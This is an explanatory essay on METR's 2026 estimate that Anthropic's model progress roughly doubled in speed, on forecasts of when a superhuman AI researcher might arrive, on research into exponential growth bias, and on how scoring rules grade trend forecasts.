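Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside to find out whether its progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people did the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they could also see benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency,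 staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old speed. This assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, and that Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the index over time and comparing their slopes.

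The interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, is wider than the interval.

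Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot use. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old speed. METR's public time horizons don't show that progress has doubled in speed either, since their latest doubling time is no shorter than the earlier one for models since 2024.

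METR warned that growth might have been unusually slow in its baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. Across all developers, though, progress was fast in that period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. If both estimates are right, and Anthropic is typical, progress in October 2026 was about 3.6 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023. Two sudden increases in speed would also explain why Epoch AI's test could not distinguish a bend in the trend from continuous acceleration.

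METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up refers to October 2026. METR thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly helped them as an assistant. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though they saw signs that this might change soon.

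The public evidence for the 80% is thin. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Other evidence points to large but much smaller gains:

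- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.
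- In a survey, METR (2026) found that participants put the rise in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and the rise in their speed at 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, a company whose AI tools made its staff four times as productive would be indifferent between keeping those tools and having its staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without them. The group thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point with Mythos.

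METR's best evidence is not public. Mowshowitz reports that METR sent Anthropic an assessment of about 100 pages, and that the company could redact anything that was not already public. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that withholding this material made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

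Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about most of what it saw. In METR's favour, it disclosed the redactions and criticized Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so access to the data would not settle the question.

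### From a speed-up to a date

METR's two figures are that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues combined them into an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 times, which is approximately 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. With METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6.

Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold would take much more than a 1.7-fold rise in employees' productivity. Part of the progress comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers do little to accelerate. If that part were half, the software half would have to go 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7. The supply of chips for experiments also limits software research, so the labour behind it would have to increase by an even larger factor. The AI Futures Project estimates that this level of acceleration is five months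 ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |
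| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further ECI point multiplies AI's help by a larger factor, which rises in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

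The research-taste method gives one of two dates, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the date is December if staff's reports of AI's past help are accurate. It is July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, because all of the gain would then fall within the past year.

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their forecasts would be too late if that feedback is strong. The labour-uplift method could instead give dates that are too early, because it relies on self-reports, which may be too high.

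The AI Futures Model has many uncertain parameters, so the forecasters run it many times with different values. For the November update, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. The filtered model's median date is earlier than those of the simple methods because the model includes the feedback from automation and because AI already has good research taste in most of the remaining runs. In the median run, AI's taste had matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

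That last assumption is hard to reconcile with METR's other findings. In the November tests, its researchers found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and Anthropic's staff still described AI mainly as an assistant. A run can match the 1.7 and pass the filter even if it gives AI too much taste and too little of something else, such as speed at writing code. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the runs that passed both tests were accelerating more slowly. This shift suggests that one measurement constrains the model poorly.

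Filtering the runs also assumes that the model's structure is right. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. The forecasters responded by trusting the few runs that had come out right, but such a large surprise is also evidence against the model or the measurement. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the model or the measurement was badly off, and a 30% chance of a reading of 1.7 or more if so. Taking the model's own probability as 4%, the chance that something is badly off rises from 10% to 45% (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 against 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036). Lifland and colleagues did look for problems in the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

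The six methods agree more closely than their evidence warrants because they are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate for one company, and others rely on Anthropic's own data or its staff's impressions. METR's ratio was 1.4 when calculated with models from all developers. If AI caused half of that increase, it would have contributed a speed-up of 1.2, which is what the forecasters assumed for May, before most of the supposed acceleration.

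The gap between the data and the forecast target is also larger than the forecast dates suggest. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and warned that the index may exaggerate improvement because such tasks are easy to check. The benchmarks at Anthropic are also increasingly saturated, which could instead hide progress. A superhuman AI researcher has to choose research directions, the ability these benchmarks measure least.

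Extrapolating from past trends can also underestimate progress. If AI soon takes over more of the research process, progress could speed up beyond anything in the past year's data, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk by mid-July.

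Companies could also choose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. In October, METR still measured Anthropic at twice its old speed.

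## Exponential growth bias

The forecasts above were calculated, but most people who hear about AI progress judge by intuition where the growth is heading. Intuitive estimates of how large an exponentially growing quantity will become are usually much too low, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias.

Exponential growth bias is only one of several reasons people underestimate future AI capabilities. METR's latest figures are a 27-hour time horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, so after three years, or ten doublings, the horizon would be about 14 years of work. Someone who accepts both figures and expects the trend to continue, but still guesses "a few months", has the bias. Someone who guesses low because she expects progress to slow down is pessimistic about the trend, and may be right. Someone who has never heard the doubling time lacks information, and someone who doubts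 the result because he dislikes it is engaging in motivated reasoning. A calculator corrects only the bias. A clean test for it therefore gives people the starting value and the growth rate, tells them that the growth continues, and keeps them from calculating.

### Extrapolating a series of numbers

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the best-known early experiment in 1975. Participants saw a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, representing pollution levels in five successive years, and predicted a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct value five years later is 22,026.

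Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarize the result in a formula. People extrapolated as if the yearly growth factor were

perceived factor = a · g^s

where g is the true factor, s is sensitivity to growth and a is a general willingness to give large numbers. An accurate person has a = 1 and s = 1. For most participants, s was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If a is 1, a person with an s of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.7 and predicts about 400. From a graph, the prediction is about 180. Adding the last year's increase of 93 five times over would give 613, so these people do worse than a straight line.

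In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers did no better than those who saw three, and their predictions were about a third as large. People probably judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more numbers cover the same stretch. Adding more models to a capability chart may likewise do little to help readers who judge it by eye.

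Students extrapolated better when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed them series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after another five years. About a quarter extrapolated correctly, and the median s rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Other students estimated when a falling series would reach a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and three-quarters of the answers were 1982 or earlier.

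Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the 1975 experiment was seriously flawed and that researchers kept citing it without noticing the flaws. Later experiments with different designs found the same error, so the case for the bias does not depend on the 1975 one.

### Loans and savings

Economists have used the idea to explain mistakes with money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". It makes savers underestimate an investment's future value, and borrowers underestimate a loan's interest rate when they infer it from the payments.

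In Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, the typical consumer who saw loan payments that implied a 50% annual rate guessed about thirty points too low. Someone who borrows $1,000 at 50% and repays it in twelve equal monthly instalments pays about $108 a month, or $291 in total interest. Dividing $291 by $1,000 gives 29%, which is too low because it ignores that the borrower owes less each month. The typical guess, about 20%, was even lower.

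Households with a stronger bias borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other characteristics. These are correlations, so unmeasured differences between households could explain part of them. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) describes a follow-up on laws that make lenders state the annual rate. Where the authorities enforced these laws, the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar rates. The laws worked without teaching anyone about compound interest, because borrowers could read the rate instead of guessing it.

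People do not seek help with questions about exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that laboratory participants overestimated their ability to answer such questions, both on their own and with a spreadsheet.

### Cases, days and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a question changes the bias. On 25 and 26 March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and most of its shops were closed, they surveyed 459 students at Swiss universities online, none of them in fields such as mathematics or physics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day, doubling every three days. Measures such as social distancing would cut growth to 9% a day, so cases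 would double every eight days.

Each student got one of four versions at random. Students saw the growth as either a daily rate or a doubling time, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the number of days until a million cases. Every version had one question about the fast growth, one about the slow growth and one about the difference the measures would make. Schonger and Sele asked the students not to use calculators and paid everyone the same, so nobody could earn more by cheating. In the table, a student shows the bias by giving too few cases, too many days or too small a benefit from the measures.

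| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, daily rate | Median answer, doubling time | Students showing the bias (rate; doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90%; 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65%; 41% |
| Cases avoided by the measures | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94%; 87% |
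| Days to 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42%; 21% |
| Days to 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54%; 28% |
| Days gained by the measures | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44%; 36% |

Going from 974 cases to about a million takes ten doublings. An answer of 256,000 amounts to eight doublings, and 15,000 to only four. Students who knew the doubling time could count in steps of three days, but it is not obvious from a rate of 26% a day that the total grows a thousandfold in a month.

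Asking students how many days the epidemic would take to reach a million cases seems to have led them to reason better. Dates are less sensitive to errors than levels are, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. If a student imagined four doublings in 30 days, reaching a million would take 76 days, yet the median student who knew only the daily rate answered 30. This also counts against the idea that students guessed low because they expected the epidemic to slow down. However, the numbers were convenient, since ten doublings of three days make exactly 30, and many students still got the time wrong.

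*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) examines the question about reducing growth more closely. A student who thinks consistently should estimate the cases avoided as the difference between her answers for fast and slow growth. In the group given doubling times, the median answers differed by 241,000, but the median estimate of cases avoided was 82,000. People therefore underestimate the effect of slowing growth by more than would be expected from their errors about growth itself.

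Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. When Schonger and Sele asked students how other participants had probably answered, 83% of those who saw daily rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times said most had guessed too low.

The results also show that no single number measures people's bias. With a = 1 in Wagenaar's formula, the median answers from the daily-rate group give an s of about 0.63 for slow growth and 0.39 for fast growth. Levy and Tasoff's model treats a person's belief as a weighted average of the true exponential and a straight line. Fitted to the same answers, it puts 15% of the weight on the exponential for slow growth and under 1% for fast growth. In both models the bias is worse when growth is faster, and AI time horizons have grown much faster than savings do.

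### Stating an AI forecast

The simplest lesson for AI forecasts is to state doubling times instead of growth rates, and to ask for dates instead of levels. METR's latest trend is growth of about 21% a month, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If people misjudged it as the Swiss students misjudged the epidemic, those given the growth rate would expect a horizon of about ten weeks of work in three years, while those given the doubling time would expect about three and a half years of work. The trend itself gives 14 years of work. It is easier to estimate when the horizon will reach a month of work (167 hours), which takes 2.6 doublings, or between nine and ten months.

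The effect of a proposal to slow AI down is also easier to grasp as a delay than as a reduction in growth. If the doubling time for horizons rose from 3.6 months to 7, few people would guess how much less horizons would grow in three years. The same change means that a thousandfold increase would take almost six years instead of three.

The form of the question may matter for AI too. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 expert survey, asking for a year produced earlier dates than asking for a probability, as one would expect from the bias. But the survey gave no growth rate, so the bias is only one possible explanation.

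Plotting data on a logarithmic axis can also reduce exponential growth bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants extrapolated 20 charts each. They underestimated most when the vertical axis was linear and the epidemic was already advanced, but their predictions could land near the target when the axis was logarithmic. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, as they are on capability charts. However, a linear or logarithmic axis can mislead readers when it doesn't suit the question, according to *The exponential growth bias in graphs*.

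Working through the doublings one at a time also helps. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they remembered slower growth than had occurred. In two further studies, people who got help with the intermediate steps showed less bias and supported social distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021) repeated the experiment with first-year political science students, who had recently studied mathematics at school, and the bias was still strong. Schonger and Sele cite some studies in which teaching partly reduced the bias and others in which it had almost no effect.

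An inverse statistic like Timmers and Wagenaar's would also work for AI. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 74 times as long as a 27-hour time horizon. On METR's trend, that ratio halves every 3.6 months and reaches one after about 22 months. This decline is easier to believe than a 74-fold increase in the horizon.

All of these remedies help people understand what a trend implies, but the forecast will still be wrong if the assumed doubling time is wrong.

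### Laypeople and AI

In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner (2024) applied this research to AI. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they ran two experiments with several hundred people in the United States. In one question, they asked participants to imagine that AI equals humans in intelligence 20 years from now and to say how positive they felt about that future. Meikle and Bonner concluded that people underestimate AI because of growth bias, and that people reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when those consequences follow from a growth rate they predicted themselves.

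The university's account gives no effect sizes. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times becomes "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), reports effect sizes for six earlier studies of the same two biases. He recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only one of the six studies was a clean test of growth bias. Its 455 participants estimated without a calculator what a one-dollar deposit would become at one of six interest rates. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for a 20-year deposit and 79% for a 40-year one. At 50% a year, almost everyone guessed too low.

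Two studies asked about AI itself, and their results point in opposite directions. In September 2017, one asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks, or when they had first done them. For four tasks that computers had already done, such as beating professional poker players, the median answers were 2020 or 2030. People's knowledge was out of date, but the question involved no growth rate, so the result cannot show that exponential growth bias was the reason.

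In the other study, 388 laypeople answered questions that earlier researchers had put to AI experts. The laypeople gave a 50% chance of machines doing most human professions by 2040, while the experts had given the same odds for 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, the laypeople said 2030 and the experts 2040. The laypeople therefore expected faster progress than the experts did, the opposite of Meikle's prediction.

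The other three studies measured motivated reasoning. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the future, from 1 to 7. The effect size η² is the share of the variation in ratings that group differences account for, and d is the gap between two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations.

| Participants | Groups compared | Mean agreement | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
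| 802 | Computers far surpass humans; far surpass chimpanzees | 4.29; 4.54 | η² = 0.01 |
| 318 of the 802, who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more | The same | 4.31; 4.89 | η² = 0.03 |
| 639 | Progress with a bad consequence; with none mentioned | 3.66; 4.16 | d = 0.39 |
| 909 | Robots replace workers; robots help workers | 3.48; 4.09 | d = 0.34 |

In the study of 802 people, each participant chose how much smarter humans (or chimpanzees) were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle calculated what those choices implied in 50 years. Someone who said that humans were a thousand times smarter and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times smarter than humans. This design removes growth bias, since Meikle did the compounding. Participants were still slightly less willing to accept the result when it concerned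 humans than when it concerned chimpanzees. Part of this reluctance may be sensible, because someone who picks 50% as today's rate has not agreed that it will last for 50 years.

The study of 909 people tested whether the two biases strengthen each other. It compared slow, moderate and fast growth in the number of jobs that robots do or help with, and found no significant interaction (p = 0.28), though Meikle acknowledges that the sample may have been too small. Participants agreed slightly less with the statements about fast growth than with those about slow growth (d = 0.20). This is poor evidence of growth bias because the statements already gave the calculated year (2055 for fast growth, 2101 for moderate and 4516 for slow), so participants had nothing to compound. Anyone might find a prediction easier to accept for 4516 than for 2055.

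These studies show that people are bad at estimating compound growth and resist bad news about AI, but not how much either tendency contributes to the public's underestimation of AI.

### Experts who calculate

Commentators often attribute exponential growth bias to specialists too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness" and gives as an example Ge and colleagues, who fitted an S-curve to METR's data. But a computer fitted their curve, so they did not rely on intuition.

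The same goes for anyone who reads a date off a fitted line on a logarithmic chart, since the line already accounts for compounding. Someone who extended the old 196-day doubling time from early 2024 would have compounded correctly but still forecast far too little growth, because the growth rate changed. Other errors come from choosing the wrong threshold or misjudging how long computing power will keep growing.

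One can test whether growth bias affected an expert's forecast by comparing the forecast with the value calculated from the starting level and doubling time the expert believes in. If the two agree, growth bias played no part. If the forecast is much lower and the expert gives no reason to expect a slowdown, the bias is a plausible cause. The bias only makes forecasts too low, so it cannot explain forecasts of AI that turned out too high.

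Experts can also show the bias when they rely on intuition. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, cites evidence of it among people with advanced training in mathematics. Researchers rely on intuition when they answer a survey without doing any calculations, or when they reject a calculated result because it looks absurd, as a 14-year time horizon within three years does. Rejecting such a result is not always an error, because a forecaster may have good reason to think that the trend will end sooner.

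### Growth that does not continue

Participants in laboratory studies are usually told that growth will continue, but real growth often levels off. A habit of guessing low may therefore work reasonably well outside the laboratory, even though it produces wrong answers in the studies.

The legend about the inventor of chess, retold by Schonger and Sele, illustrates two errors, underestimating exponential growth and ignoring its limits. The inventor asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The ruler agrees because he cannot imagine how much rice that is. But a forecaster who expected the inventor to receive 2^64 − 1 grains would also have been wrong, because the whole harvest was smaller than that. Meikle gives the example of a disease whose cases double every day until everyone on Earth is infected by day 34. A real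 disease would slow down well before then, because infected people would meet fewer and fewer others who could still catch it.

Experts made the opposite error during the pandemic, according to *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge*. German politicians, journalists and scientists warned that infections would rise exponentially unless the country took special measures, and one of the experts told the public that people do not understand exponential growth. Before the lockdown, however, a straight line fitted the daily number of people falling ill much better than an exponential curve did (R² of 0.96 against 0.42). The data cover a short period in which people may already have been changing their behaviour, so they do not show what would have happened without precautions.

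In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection to the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that its defenders have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. A reader can understand what those assumptions imply and still doubt them, so pointing out that humans are bad at exponentials does not answer the objection.

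Laypeople's cautious forecasts may sometimes be more accurate than experts' forecasts. Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. He contrasted this with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who expected it by 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. At the end of 2026, people still drove the great majority of those miles.

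Expecting a trend to last too long and underestimating exponential growth can cause about equally large errors. A forecaster who extrapolates METR's trend for three years, when it stops after two, gets an estimate ten times too high. Over the same number of doublings, ten, the median Swiss student who knew the doubling time gave an estimate four times too low, and the median student who knew only the daily growth rate gave one 67 times too low.

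## How a trend forecast is scored

A factor such as "four times too low" measures how far a guess missed, but not how sure the forecaster was. Statisticians use scoring rules to grade forecasts that give probabilities or ranges. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a penalty, so a lower score is better.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to a time horizon above 24 hours scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

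The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% but states p can expect a Brier score of (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when p is 0.7. If the penalty were the gap between p and y, without the square, this person could expect 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

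The two scores differ most over confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, while a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score. For example, suppose that five events all happen, and that a bold forecaster gave 95% to four of them and 2% to the fifth, while a cautious one gave 55% to each. The bold forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.19 against 0.20), but the cautious one has the better logarithmic score (0.60 against 0.82). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the two scores can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so the same forecasts could rank differently on each.

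### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

One way to score a forecast of a number is to divide the possible values into ranges and score the probability given to the range that contains the outcome. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders on a prediction-market site spread their probabilities over ten ranges. They put 17% on 3.5 to 4 months, the range that contains METR's November figure of 3.6. If the question resolves to that range, their logarithmic score is 1.77, where lower is better, compared with 2.30 for someone who gave each range 10%. But the 18% they put on 3 to 3.5 months does not improve their score, although those values are nearly right.

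The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for near misses. Its formula is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − o(x))² dx

where F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of x or less, and o(x) is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared bracket is a Brier score for the question "will it be x or less?", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity. For a forecast of a single number with no range, it equals the ordinary error.

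Traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* market at one point gave a 71% chance to a horizon above 16 hours, 53% to one above 20, 34% to one above 24, 27% to one above 30 and 5% to one above 50. This was evidently before Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. If the final result is 27 hours, and the probabilities change linearly between the listed thresholds, the CRPS is about 4.3 hours. A forecast of exactly 20 hours, close to the traders' median, would get a worse score of 7 hours.

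### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities predict. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. To check calibration, a scorer groups forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still tell people very little. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives an 80% chance to 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and a 20% chance to the other 50, of which 10 happen. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has a better score of 0.16 because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

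Checking calibration takes many questions. If events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen 80% of the time, it takes about 85 independent questions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

One outcome outside an 80% range does not show that a forecaster is overconfident, because a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five. If an overconfident forecaster's 80% ranges miss half the time, a miss is 2.5 times as likely from that forecaster as from a calibrated one. A reader who had put the chance of overconfidence at 25% should therefore raise it to about 45% after one miss. Three misses on three independent questions would raise it from 25% to about 84%.

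The size of a miss also matters. If errors follow a bell curve, an outcome three times as far from the median as the edge of the range should occur about once in 8,000 forecasts. One miss that large is strong evidence that the range was too narrow.

### Errors in doublings and in months

Hours are a poor unit for the error of an exponential forecast, because the same mistake about the growth rate produces a larger error in hours the longer the horizon gets. Percentages are lopsided. A forecast four times too low is off by 75%, and one four times too high is off by 300%. Counting in doublings treats the two alike:

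error in doublings = log₂(forecast / outcome)

The result is −2 for the low forecast and +2 for the high one. Multiplying this error by the forecaster's doubling time gives the number of months by which the forecast date was early or late for the level actually reached.

### From 59 minutes to 27 hours

When Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, the longest time horizon was 59 minutes. About 20 months later, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. A forecaster in March 2025 who assumed a doubling time of d months would have predicted 59 × 2^(20/d) minutes for the later date. The table shows this prediction for the March 2025 paper's long-run doubling time of seven months, for four months, and for the 104 days (3.4 months) that the same paper gave for 2024 models alone.

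| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast | Error in hours | Error in doublings | Forecast date for 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours | 20 too low | 1.9 too low | 13 months late |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 31 hours | 4 too high | 0.2 too high | 1 month early |
| 3.4 months | 5.9 | 57 hours | 30 too high | 1.1 too high | 4 months early |

The 57-hour forecast has the largest error in hours, but its error in doublings is little more than half that of the seven-hour forecast. The actual rise was 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The most accurate rate was therefore between the two in the paper, but one outcome can't show whether a person who chose four months had good judgement or good luck.

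This comparison is weaker because the 59 minutes and the 27 hours come from different sets of tasks. When METR (2026) made an earlier change to its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 0.6 doublings and that of a late-2023 GPT-4 fell by 1.2. A shift of that size in November would be several times the four-month forecaster's error. METR needed new tasks because the old ones cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

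The outcome is uncertain even within one suite. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. If the November figure is equally uncertain, the choice of tasks alone could put it anywhere from about 14 to 54 hours. The seven-hour forecast was therefore clearly too low, but the evidence barely shows which of the other two was more accurate.

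### The baseline

A forecaster's score means little until it is compared with the score of a baseline, which is a forecast anyone could have made without special insight. This is because some questions are much easier than others. For example, predicting in 2025 that time horizons would grow took no skill. For AI capability, the obvious baseline is a continuation of the past trend. Dividing the forecaster's score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from 1 gives a skill score, which is 0 for a forecaster who only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect forecast.

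In January 2026, Cotra forecast the time horizon for the end of the year, using the long-run trend as a baseline. She calculated that the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Her own judgement added only about a third of a doubling, so a score for the whole forecast would mostly measure the trend's accuracy.

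The Manifold traders' CRPS is about 0.27 when calculated in doublings instead of hours. The same baseline, a bell curve around the trend with a standard error of half a doubling, scores 0.26 if it is centred on 20 hours and 0.36 if it is centred on 18. The traders' skill score is therefore between roughly zero and 0.25, based on a single outcome.

The baseline has to be fixed in advance, because "the trend" can mean several things. The forecaster in the table who expected 57 hours was much more accurate than a baseline with a seven-month doubling time, but much less accurate than one with a four-month doubling time.

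### Few independent outcomes

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent tests. If progress speeds up, everyone who relied on the old rate will forecast time horizons and Epoch Capabilities Index scores that are too low, and most dates too late. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 had this effect. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

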